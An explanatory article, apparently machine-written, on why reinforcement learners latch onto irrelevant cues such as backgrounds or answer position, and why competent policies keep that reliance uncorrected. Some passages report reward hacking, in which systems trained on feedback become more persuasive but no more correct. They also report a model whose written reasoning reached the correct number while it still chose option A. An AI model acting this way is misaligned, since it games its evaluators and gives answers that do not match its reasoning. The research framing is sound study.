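# How reinforcement learners come to rely on irrelevant variables, and why they stay competent while doing so

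## Learning from reward, and what makes a variable irrelevant

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves at a task by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. The score reflects how well the program did, but not why. The program can therefore come to act on things that happened to be present when it scored well, such as the colour of a background or the position of an answer in a list. It may continue to do its job well until those things change.

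### Trial and error

Training runs in a loop. At each step the learner receives an observation, such as the pixels of a screen, the joint angles of a robot or the text of a question, and responds with an action. The environment, which is whatever the learner acts on, then changes, and the learner receives a single number called the reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

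At the start, the policy is close to random. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm updates the network's parameters so that actions that came before high returns become more probable and actions that came before low returns become less probable. The updated policy then produces new episodes, and the cycle repeats many times. The hard part is working out which observations and actions caused the reward, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

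A network that learns to sort photographs from labelled examples gets the correct label with each picture, whatever it guessed. A reinforcement learner gets a reward only for the action it took. If pushing left scores a point, the learner does not find out whether pushing right would have scored one too. Its actions also determine what it observes next, so it gathers its own training data. Classifiers still pick up accidental patterns involving irrelevant variables, because a label gives the right answer without the reason for it.

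### Irrelevance by intervention

Correlation can't define an irrelevant variable, because a variable can predict the right action perfectly throughout training and still have no bearing on the task. The definition needs the distinction in causal inference between seeing a variable take some value and setting it to that value. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with sailors and scurvy. P(Y | X = fruit) describes the health of sailors who happen to eat fruit, who may differ from the rest of the crew in other ways. P(Y | do(X = fruit)) describes the crew's health if everyone had to eat fruit, so it reflects the effect of fruit rather than those other differences.

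The same move works for actions. Split the observation into x, everything that belongs to the task, and z, the variable under suspicion, and let A*(x, z) be the set of actions with the highest expected return. Then z is irrelevant if

A*(x, z) = A*(x, z′) for every x and every pair of values z and z′.

A variable is irrelevant if changing it while holding the task fixed leaves the right action the same. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns in sunny California to treat a blue sky as a sign that it may safely accelerate, and then fails in cloudy Seattle. If the road, traffic and speed stay the same, clouds don't change whether the car should accelerate. Rain can change the right action because a wet road lengthens the braking distance, but in that case the road has changed along with the sky.

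This definition concerns which action is right, not how much the action earns. Doubling the prize at the end of a maze changes the return but not the way out. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, used a similar standard, which they called policy irrelevance. They looked for features that make no difference to optimal behaviour, so that a learner could ignore them in other domains of similar structure. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, use a stricter standard. They count a variable as superfluous only if it belongs to none of the smallest sets of variables that suffice to predict both the rewards and what happens next. The size of the prize would be irrelevant by Jong and Stone's standard but not superfluous by this one. The looser standard is enough for judging what a learner does, as opposed to what it can predict.

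### Noise, planted cues and the learner's own routine

Some irrelevant variables are pure noise. The Distracting Control Suite, a benchmark described by Kirk and colleagues, can change the colours of objects in a simulated control task. If the colours vary at random, they give no information about which action is best, so a learner with enough experience gains nothing by attending to them. Noise can still slow learning, and a colour may coincide with success by chance in a short training run. In *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna ask whether return alone can teach a network to ignore variables that are no use to the task. To test this, they give the network an adjustable mask over its inputs.

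A cue is more troublesome because it correlates with the correct action or with reward during training. Often this link comes from how somebody set up the training. da Costa Cunha and colleagues deliberately built such a link into CartPole, a standard exercise in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. To the four physical readings they added eight numbers that indicated the correct push during training but became noise at the test. A standard learner earned an average return of 416 out of a possible 500 while the signal lasted, and 15 afterwards. The same kind of learner earned 500 both times when the eight numbers were hidden from it. The Californian sky is also such a cue, though nobody planted it deliberately.

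The learner's own routine can also create a cue. Suau and colleagues put a learner in a maze where a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals holds the reward. Once the learner always goes up for green and down for purple, its location reveals the colour and it no longer needs to remember the signal. The researchers call this policy confounding. The learner needs its location to steer, but location doesn't affect which goal is right, so a learner that relies on it to choose a goal can end up at the wrong one if it slips onto the other path.

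### A faulty reward and a faulty lesson

The reward may be the reason a learner acts on something irrelevant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which AI systems trained on feedback became more convincing to the people judging their answers, although the answers were right no more often. The systems learned to be persuasive because persuasiveness earned the reward. This problem is usually called goal misspecification, and the resulting behaviour is called reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a stand-in reward is hackable if it gives a strictly higher score to one policy than to another that is strictly better by the true reward.

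But even when the reward is right, the learner may learn to pursue the wrong thing, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), a game player earned reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. After the coin was moved, the player still ran to the end.

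A practical way to tell these faults apart is to check whether the odd behaviour still earns reward once circumstances change. The same evaluators will still reward a persuasive wrong answer, but running past the coin earns nothing. The faults therefore need different remedies, since a better reward function would not have helped the coin player, whose reward function was already correct. Both faults can also occur in one system, a case that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows for.

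The distinction is less clear than these examples suggest. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained language models on a version in which the correct answer was always option A. Every rewarded answer was factually correct, so by this distinction the result is misgeneralisation, yet the paper's title uses the term "reward hacking". The paper describes the reward as correct for each example but underspecified for the policy as a whole. Putting every right answer in the same place is arguably a mistake in specifying the task, but the mistake lies in the choice of training questions, and rewriting the reward function would not remove it.

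### Why the training score is no help

In the option-A experiment, a policy that works out each problem and picks the matching option takes the same action on every training question as a policy that picks A without reading. Both receive the same rewards, so further scoring on such questions can't distinguish them. The same is true of any task in which a cue determines the right action throughout training, because a policy that uses only the cue and a policy that uses only the task produce the same actions, and therefore the same episodes and returns. New questions from the same source don't help either if the correct answer is still at A. According to Kirk and colleagues, much reinforcement learning research even tested policies in exactly the environment they had trained in.

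*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this ambiguity and proves a theorem about one case of it. If the training feedback comes from a fallible evaluator, a learner may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of learning to be honest, even if the evaluator was always right during training.

Suppose now that the cue matches the right action 98 times in 100. A policy that follows the cue scores 98, while a policy that solves the task without it scores 100 if it never errs and 90 if it errs once in ten. Anyone choosing by score would pick the cue-following policy over the imperfect solver. Something similar happened in the CartPole study when da Costa Cunha and colleagues made the pole three times heavier. In training, the learner with access to the cue averaged 490 and the learner without it averaged 346. At the test, the first averaged 14 and the second 347.

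### The counterfactual test

Finding out whether a learner relies on a cue requires an intervention, much like the one that defines irrelevance. The tester presents the same task twice, once with the cue and once without, and compares what the learner does:

reliance = P(action | task, cue present) − P(action | task, cue absent).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, applied this to a language model that could search the web or run Python code. During training they put a tag reading REFERENCE in front of factual questions, where searching helps, and left mathematics problems untagged. When they then put the tag in front of school mathematics problems, the model searched the web on 21.3% of them, compared with 1.2% of the same problems without the tag, a difference of 20.1 percentage points. The difference was 1.4 points for a model trained on the same questions without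 tags and 0.2 points for the untrained model, so training with the tag accounts for nearly all of the 20.1 points. Yang and colleagues also require that the extra action bring no advantage, since otherwise the model could be taking it more often because it helps.

Accuracy changed much less than behaviour did, falling from 89.2% without the tag to 86.4% with it. A model can run a pointless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so a drop in accuracy is a weak measure of reliance. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) nevertheless uses the accuracy gap between a set of mathematics problems and a modified version of the set as its proxy. Such a gap detects reliance only where it leads to wrong answers.

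The comparison is fair only if nothing but the cue has changed, which is easier to ensure for a tag than for a variable embedded in a longer record. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the segment that contains the variable and leave the rest alone. Because this rewriting takes effort, it can help to screen suspected variables first. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for text classifiers that searches existing data for examples that contain the cue but whose correct label differs from the one associated with it. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, the variable is worth testing properly. This screen can't be run on a training set like Mishra and colleagues', which has no examples where the cue and the correct label disagree.

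*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) calls a learner that does not rely on a variable counterfactually invariant to it. For example, a program that rates the sentiment of reviews should return the same rating if "tasty Mexican food" is changed to "tasty Indian food". Whether a variable is irrelevant depends on the task, and problems arise when the learner is not invariant to an irrelevant variable. Such a test covers only the variables someone has thought to change, so passing it for one variable is no evidence of invariance to another.

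### Lost skill and competent error

A learner that fails after a change may have stopped functioning, or it may be competently doing something else. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in the same learner in *Goal Misgeneralization*. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, in a simulated landscape with obstacles, by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner capably around the obstacles. It lost reward at sphere after sphere and scored worse than if it had done nothing, even though it could observe its past rewards.

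Langosco and colleagues formalise this contrast by comparing how probable the learner's path is under a model of a goal-pursuing agent and under a model of an unoptimised device. If the path is more probable under the agent model and the reward is low, they call the failure goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues add that the learner must still be capable of the intended task. On their definition, a learner counts as pursuing another goal if its behaviour amounts to doing some other task well, whether or not it has an inner wish to do so. The distinction matters in practice because improving a learner's general competence should help with lost skill but may make a competent error worse, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues for learners that plan ahead.

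On multiple-choice questions, the pattern of errors helps to distinguish a model that has forgotten its mathematics from one that has learned the position rule and picks A wherever the right answer is. Forgetting alone would not be expected to make a model favour one option. Mishra and colleagues also found models that reached the correct number in their written working and still chose A.

The way a learner fails doesn't show whether it was relying on an irrelevant cue. The CartPole learner that dropped from 416 to 15 let the pole fall almost at once, which looks like plain incompetence. Yet the physics hadn't changed, and its four useful readings were as good as before. Its cue had turned into noise, which made it push erratically. Shah and colleagues' learner, by contrast, went somewhere definite because its cue still led there.

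## How reward gets credited to irrelevant variables

The CartPole learner came to depend on eight useless inputs because training uses the score to change the network, and the calculation doesn't account for whether an input had anything to do with that score.

### The update rule

Many reinforcement learners, including the CartPole one, follow a policy gradient, which is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that expected return rises. Computing it exactly would mean averaging over every possible episode, so the training algorithm estimates it from a sample. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, give the classic estimator, known as REINFORCE:

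gradient ≈ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) × (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …)

∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction of parameter change that most increases the probability of the action the learner took at step t, given what it observed. The bracket is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. The algorithm multiplies the two, sums over the steps and moves the parameters slightly in the resulting direction. After a good episode, every action the learner took becomes more probable when it next observes something similar.

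A very simple policy shows what this does to a single input. Suppose there are two actions, left and right. The policy multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p of going right. For one step, the rule becomes

change in wᵢ ∝ return × (a − p) × xᵢ,

where a is 1 if the learner went right and 0 if it went left. The first two factors are the same for every input. Only the third differs, and it is just the value that the input happened to have. If the angle of the pole and a meaningless number both stood at 0.3, their weights change by the same amount.

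Most algorithms replace the return with the advantage, which is the return minus the average return the learner could expect in that situation. This makes the estimate less noisy. For instance, if every return in a game is positive, the raw rule reinforces bad actions too, only less than good ones. But using the advantage changes the first factor, not the third.

Timing also causes misplaced credit. Each reward reinforces every action that came before it, and algorithms usually shrink the credit by a constant factor for each step between the action and the reward. With a factor of 0.99, an action 100 steps before the reward gets 37% of the credit it would get at the moment of the reward. So if a learner picks up a key, wanders aimlessly and then opens a door for a reward, the last steps of the wandering get more credit than picking up the key. Training methods for language models often spread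 one score evenly over every token of an answer, so tokens that didn't affect the score get as much credit as those that did.

Meulemans and colleagues replaced closeness in time with a counterfactual question: would the learner still have got the reward if it had acted differently? They measure an action's contribution as

P(rewarding outcome | situation, action) / P(rewarding outcome | situation) − 1,

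which is zero for an action that made no difference. On a task with a key and a door, their method kept working as they lengthened the gap between the two, while the usual methods got worse. However, the method sorts out which actions deserve credit, and the inputs are a separate matter. If the learner turned the right way while a green light was on, the turn deserves its credit, and the update still passes some of it to the weight on the green light.

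### Luck in a small batch

An input can gain weight by chance. If a feature varies at random, its long-run correlation with reward is zero, but in a batch of 64 one-step episodes the correlation scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√64, or 1/8. That is harmless for one feature, but an image contains thousands, and the most correlated of 1,000 independent features will typically have a correlation of about 0.4. The update changes that feature's weight as much as it would if the feature were a real cause of reward with the same correlation.

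Accidental correlations differ from batch to batch, so the weight changes they cause tend to cancel out, while changes from a real cause add up, though this can take many batches. Suppose one relevant feature has a steady correlation of 0.4 with reward, all the features are on the same scale, and each batch moves every weight in proportion to its feature's correlation with reward. After one batch, the 1,000 irrelevant weights together affect the decision about ten times as much as the relevant one, in a random direction. Their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of batches, while the relevant feature's effect grows in proportion to the number of batches, so the two are equal after about 100 batches.

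The cancelling also requires fresh experience. If the learner trains on a fixed set of 200 game levels, a feature that happens to coincide with success across those levels does so on every pass. The standard deviation of these chance correlations is then about 0.07, and the highest among 1,000 features is about 0.23, however many episodes the learner plays. With only two levels, any feature that differs between them correlates perfectly with everything else that differs between them. Lyle (2022) warns in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that irrelevant variables can make linear methods generalise worse even when they are uncorrelated with anything useful. Training on random rewards, which researchers have tried with language models, is the extreme case, because only chance links an answer to its reward.

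### A cause and a cue that always occur together

When a cue always accompanies the real cause of reward, the learner splits the credit between them, and more data from the same source doesn't help it tell them apart.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, and one relevant feature always indicates the correct one. A cue of strength k always indicates the same action. The logit of the correct action, meaning the logarithm of its odds, is

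logit = w_c + k·w_z,

where w_c is the weight on the relevant feature and w_z the weight on the cue. Both weights start at zero, and training stops when the logit reaches 4, which corresponds to 98% correct.

With k = 1, the two inputs are always equal, so every update raises both weights by the same amount until they stop at 2 each. Weights of 4 and 0 would have scored just as well without using the cue, but following the gradient from zero leads to the even split. Removing the cue after training lowers the logit to 2, and the policy is then right 88% of the time. Reversing the cue so that it indicates the wrong action makes the two inputs' contributions cancel, and the policy chooses at random.

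| Cue strength k | w_c | w_z | Correct with cue | Cue removed | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cue) | 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 98% | 69% | 8% |

The cue also picks up less weight if the policy is already competent when the cue appears, because the policy has less to gain from further updates. Suppose it had already learned the task fairly well, so that w_c began at 3. With k = 1, each weight then needs to rise by only 0.5. The policy is still correct 97% of the time when the cue is removed, and 95% of the time when it is reversed.

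*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger version of this situation, based on a standard problem in control theory, the linear-quadratic regulator. The learner has to steer a system towards rest as efficiently as possible, and its policy is a single matrix that multiplies the observation. By default, the observation had 100 inputs that described the system in the same way in every level, and 1,000 distractors that described it in a way that changed from level to level. Within one level, a policy can therefore perform perfectly while taking any fraction of its action from the first 100 inputs and the rest from the distractors. On a new level, the part that came from the distractors is wrong.

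The gradient in this task was computed exactly rather than estimated from sampled episodes, so chance variation between batches played no role. The learner still did worse on new levels than on its training levels, and the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of distractors. Adding linear layers to the policy narrowed the gap, even though the extra layers don't let it represent any new functions.

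Song and colleagues calculated the final weights for a simplified version in which the system moves only once. If the weights start at zero and the policy trains on m levels with unrelated distractors, the true features end up with m/(m+1) of the weight they should have. That is half for one level, the same even split as in the made-up example, and 91% for ten. The share rises because the true features gain weight in every level, while each set of distractors gains weight only in its own. With ten state variables and 1,000 distractors, their formula predicts that a policy trained on one level will have about 25% of the loss on new levels that it would have if it did nothing, and a policy trained on ten will have about 1%.

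Those figures assume weights that start at zero, but networks normally start with random weights. Training doesn't change any part of the starting weights that has no effect on the training levels. In the same example with ten levels, starting weights with a standard deviation of 1 bring the expected cost on a new level to about 50, of which shared credit accounts for only 0.05. A policy that did nothing would have a cost of 5. So a learner can also respond to distractors that reward never reinforced, because its starting weights made it do so and training didn't correct them.

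Most reinforcement learning uses neither exact gradients nor linear policies, so Song and colleagues repeated the design with neural networks and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on simulated physical tasks. They trained on ten levels. One transformation, the same in every level, mapped the state to 30 outputs, and another, which varied by level, mapped it to 100. Training noticeably improved performance on new levels in some tasks, including CartPole, but not in others. The fractions from the one-step case therefore don't hold here, and how much harm the distractors do depends on the task.

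### Stronger cues take more of the credit

In the bottom row of the table, the cue is twice as strong as the relevant feature (k = 2). The cue's weight grows twice as fast, and each unit of that weight moves the logit twice as far, so the cue supplies k²/(1 + k²) of the logit, or four fifths. The policy therefore reaches 98% when the weight on the relevant feature is only 0.8, compared with 4 when there is no cue. It also gets there five times as fast, so the cue looks like an improvement on a training curve.

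Researchers first described this effect in networks that learn from labelled examples. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Once a network classifies an example correctly using the common feature, that example contributes little to the gradient, so the network learns little from it about the rarer feature.

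*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) defines this effect formally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The made-up example meets this definition, since w_c falls from 4 to 2 to 0.8 as the cue gets stronger. The paper proves that starvation occurs in a simplified model of a wide network that learns to sort examples into two classes, when two features of unequal strength overlap in the data.

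They also showed this with points on a plane. When the two classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units used both axes to separate them. The researchers then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes by a small margin. The network now used the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. Training for longer didn't change this, and neither did several common remedies, such as penalising large weights or switching off random units during training. Penalising large outputs did make the network use both axes again.

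These results concern classification, but there is good reason to expect the same in reinforcement learning. For a classifier, the push towards the correct answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that it already gives that answer. For a policy that earns 1 for the correct action and 0 otherwise, the average push is p(1 − p). As p rises from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.98, 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.02 and p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to about 0.02, so almost nothing remains to strengthen the weaker feature.

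Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation can help when the dominant feature is as reliable after training as during it, because ignoring the weaker features can keep a network from fitting noise. Starvation becomes a problem when the dominant feature is the irrelevant cue.

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used a harsher version of the linear control task. They scaled the true features down to a tenth of the distractors' size and trained on only two environments. If one extends the one-step calculation of Song and colleagues to these proportions, the true features should end up doing about 2% of the work. Every method that Agarwal and colleagues tried solved the training environments. They then measured how much more each policy cost in new environments than a controller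 that could see the true state:

| Method | 500 distractors | 1,000 distractors | 10,000 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra linear layers | 25.8 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Search for a policy that suits all training environments | 32.6 | 27.3 | 24.8 |
| Penalty that favours zero weights | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Matching of equivalent observations | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The extra layers that had helped Song and colleagues were little use here. The search for a policy that suits all the training environments was designed for this kind of problem, but any policy that is perfect in each environment passes its test, and a policy can be perfect in both while using their distractors. The method that worked trained the network to represent two observations alike if they call for the same behaviour now and later. In this task, such a pair shows the same state with different distractors, so the network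 has to discard the distractors to match them. But finding these pairs requires knowing the optimal behaviour in the training environments, or a good approximation to it.

The cue had two advantages in the CartPole study by da Costa Cunha and colleagues. It had eight inputs while the physics had four, and the researchers set its "shortcut strength" to 5. The number of inputs alone would matter, since eight copies of a cue with k = 1 would supply eight ninths of the logit in the made-up example. The researchers also tested a pole twice as long, with much the same result as for the standard and heavy poles. The learner that saw the cue dropped from 460 to 23 when the cue was replaced with noise, while the learner without it scored 487 both times. Analysis showed that the first learner's network used both the cue and the physics inputs.

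With both the standard pole and the long one, the learner that had the cue scored lower in training than the learner without it, even while the cue still worked. So it can't have come to rely on the cue because doing so led to the best available policy. Policy-gradient updates only make small changes that raise return from the current policy, and using a strong cue raises return quickly early in training. Each average comes from only three to five training runs, and the researchers didn't vary the strength of the cue, so we can't tell from this study how much of the reliance came from the cue's strength and how much from shared credit.

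### Predicting the score

A policy can also pick up irrelevant variables indirectly, from the part of the network that predicts the return. Many policy-gradient algorithms train this predictor, called the critic, because they need its estimates to calculate the advantage. In agents that learn from images, the critic and the policy have commonly shared most of one network.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this sharing causes harm because the critic needs information that the policy does not. Their example comes from Ninja, one of 16 games with automatically generated levels in the Procgen benchmark. Two levels open with the character in the same position, one against a black background and one against blue. The correct move in both is to the right. But a trained learner finishes the first level in 24 steps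 and the second in 50, and the reward of 10 for reaching the goal is discounted more the later it comes. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99 per step, the two openings would be worth 7.9 and 6.1.

The opening scene doesn't show how long the level is. To predict both values correctly, the critic has to identify the level, which it can do from the background. The shared network therefore learns to detect backgrounds. The policy then receives background features as inputs, and they can gain weight through luck, shared credit or strength, like any other features.

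There is decent evidence that critics memorise levels. In one Ninja level, the value predicted by a PPO learner trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly during the episode, as it should if the network had memorised how many steps remained. The value predicted by a learner trained on 10,000 levels did not follow this pattern.

The evidence that this memory harms the policy varies in quality. Raileanu and Fergus trained six learners on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that those with less accurate critics did better on new levels. This is weak evidence of harm, because training on more levels makes values harder to memorise and also teaches the policy more. Less accurate critics would therefore go with better performance on new levels even if sharing a network did no harm.

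Their comparison of network designs is stronger. Giving the policy and the critic separate networks doesn't work well on its own, because the critic's training signal helps a shared network learn useful features. In earlier experiments, agents with fully separate networks made little progress on many tasks, even in training. Raileanu and Fergus also separated the networks, but had the policy network predict the advantage, which depends much less on how many steps remain. On a scale where standard PPO scores 100, this design scored 131 on the training levels and 162 on new ones. A rival method called PPG, which keeps separate networks but still uses the critic's signal to adjust the policy, scored 145 in training and 152 on new levels. Doing better on familiar levels but worse on new ones is what one would expect if information about particular levels was leaking into PPG's policy.

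They also tested two intermediate designs on four games. One added advantage prediction but kept a single network, and the other used separate networks but had the policy network predict values instead of advantages. Both did worse on new levels than the full design, which suggests that value prediction itself hurts generalization when it shapes the policy's features.

New Procgen levels differ in layout as well as background, so these scores don't isolate reliance on backgrounds. A narrower test used simulated control tasks with a background video chosen from a list at the start of each episode. The separated design also beat PPO and PPG on these tasks. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledged that they had no firm theory of why predicting the advantage helps.

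*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later put part of the argument in terms of information. The value of a situation depends on everything that can follow it in that level, while the best action often doesn't. An ideal critic representation should therefore generally contain more information about which level the learner is in than an ideal policy representation. The paper adds that when the critic and policy share a network with limited capacity, features that serve the critic can crowd out features that the policy needs. In its worked example, a representation that predicts values perfectly doesn't contain enough information to choose the right action.

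Lyle found a related problem in how critics learn. Many critics adjust each prediction towards the next reward plus their own prediction for the following step. According to Lyle's analysis, this fits abrupt differences in value between similar situations before smooth trends, which pushes the network towards memorising each situation separately. Lyle then trained new networks to imitate already-trained Procgen players, so that the new networks learned the actions without predicting values. This slightly narrowed the gap in performance between training levels and new ones in most games, though not in Maze, and the results were more mixed where the gap had been large. The critic's influence is probably only part of why these players did worse on new levels.

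## Why good performance leaves the flaw in place

Reward can also reduce how much a learner relies on a cue, but only through episodes in which following the cue lowers the learner's reward. A learner that already performs well has few such episodes and learns little from each one.

### An illustration with two weights

Take the made-up policy from the discussion of shared credit, with a cue as strong as the relevant feature, and let the cue sometimes be wrong. With probability p it indicates the correct action, and otherwise it indicates the other one. If σ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability, the policy's success rate is

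J = p·σ(w_c + w_z) + (1 − p)·σ(w_c − w_z).

This is an illustration, not a model of any real network, but it is simple enough to solve exactly. The sum of the weights determines how well the policy does when the cue is right, and the difference determines how well it does when the cue is wrong. If training follows the exact gradient of J, they change at these rates:

sum: 2p·σ′(w_c + w_z)

difference: 2(1 − p)·σ′(w_c − w_z)

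Here σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which again shrinks towards zero as the policy becomes reliable. The policy therefore learns to withstand a misleading cue only from episodes that contain one.

At p = 1 there are no such episodes. Only the sum of the weights affects the score, so the even split between cue and cause lasts however long training continues. At p = 0.9 the cue's weight climbs to about 1.27, then drifts back towards ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), about 1.1, and stays there. The cause's weight, w_c, keeps growing, so the cue has less and less effect on behaviour.

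The table shows policies that start with both weights at zero and take steps of 0.1 times the gradient.

| How often the cue is right | Training score after 1,000 updates | Correct when the cue is wrong, after 1,000 updates | Correct when the cue is wrong, after 100,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 93.6% | 99.95% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 50% |

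After 1,000 updates the training scores are within a percentage point of one another, and the policy that depends most on the cue has the best score. An engineer who stopped training the third policy then would see 99% success, but the policy would succeed only slightly more than half the time when the cue was wrong.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved a similar result for linear classifiers. Early in training, when the classifier does about equally badly on every example, gradient descent raises the cue's weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Later updates would undo this, but the gradients are tiny by then, so the cue's influence relative to the relevant feature shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. It shrinks more slowly the more reliable the cue was. In the illustration, the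 ratio of w_z to w_c at p = 0.9 also falls slowly, from 0.31 after 1,000 updates to 0.18 after 10,000 and 0.13 after 100,000.

Nagarajan and colleagues also tested for the effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a cue that matched the class in one copy and contradicted it in the other. Then they duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. The duplicates added no new information, yet networks trained on the lopsided set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on the balanced one. This held for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

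### Skill makes the flaw cheap

Suppose a policy has already acquired a cue weight of 1, and the cue then stops being informative (p = 0.5). Relying on it now costs reward, so the gradient pushes w_z down. How hard it pushes depends on how good the policy is at the task:

- With w_c = 3, the push is 0.044, and the reliance costs about 2 extra failures in 100 episodes.
- With w_c = 8, the push is 0.0004, and the reliance costs about 1 extra failure in 5,500 episodes.

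Halving the cue's weight takes about 240 updates in the less skilled policy and about 30,000 in the more skilled one. These figures assume the exact gradient. A learner estimating the gradient from sampled episodes would often have no failures to learn from, because the skilled policy fails only about once in 1,900 episodes. With batches of 16 episodes, about one batch in 120 would contain a failure.

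One failure in 5,500 doesn't matter under training conditions, but the cue weight remains, and conditions can change. If the relevant feature is ten times fainter than it was in training, it adds only 0.8 to the logit, while a misleading cue still subtracts 1. The skilled policy is then right 45% of the time, compared with 69% if it had no cue weight. If instead the cue is ten times stronger than it was in training, a misleading one leaves the policy right 12% of the time. Competence on clear cases therefore hides a small flaw and protects it from correction, and the flaw can reappear on hard or unusual cases.

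Engineers run into the same loss of signal when they train language models on problems with checkable answers. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. If all the answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, measured the effect on a small reasoning model. They sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems and picked out 2,147 on which the model failed between one and seven times. Ordinary training on these problems raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.7%. They then took one of the rare wrong answers to each problem, cut it off at a point from which the model recovered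 about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. This raised the average to 44.5%, slightly more than training on the same number of new, harder problems (44.0%). The model still had mistakes to learn from, but ordinary sampling seldom produced them.

Reinforcing correct answers more strongly is no substitute for informative failures. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on problems that the untrained model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. They had the model write deliberately wrong solutions and put two of these in each group of eight. Averaged across eight benchmarks, the smaller model scored 31.5 with this method, compared with 28.9 with ordinary GRPO, and the larger model scored 41.2, compared with 38.7. They also tried adding imaginary zero scores to each group, which puts every correct answer above the group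 average without adding any information. The best version of this helped the smaller model (30.7) but left the larger one at 35.9, well below its score with ordinary GRPO.

The two studies show that reward-based training can stall while a model still has errors to correct. Reliance on an irrelevant cue could be among the things left uncorrected, though neither study looked for such cues. Manufactured failures would help correct that reliance only if the cue had caused some of them.

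### Actions the learner has stopped trying

In the illustration, the policy meets misleading cues at a fixed rate whatever it does, but in most reinforcement learning, the learner's own choices determine what it finds out. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a book on economic theory, observes that people cannot learn the consequences of things they do not do, unless they deliberately experiment.

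Policy gradient methods can be slow to replace a good action with a better one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies policies that store a separate logit for every action. In a one-step problem, the gradient for an action's logit is the action's probability multiplied by its advantage, so the logit of an action the policy almost never takes barely changes, however good the action is. In one example, three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts by choosing the worst one 94% of the time. If the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy soon finds the best. If the best starts at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the second-best becomes dominant first. The best action then has a small probability and an advantage of only 0.1, so the policy shifts towards it slowly.

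In problems with many steps, the delay can be far longer. According to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), this kind of learner always reaches the best policy eventually, but it can take exponentially long when the best action's probability is close to zero. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that a small gradient may therefore mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it visits the better situations too rarely to learn about them.

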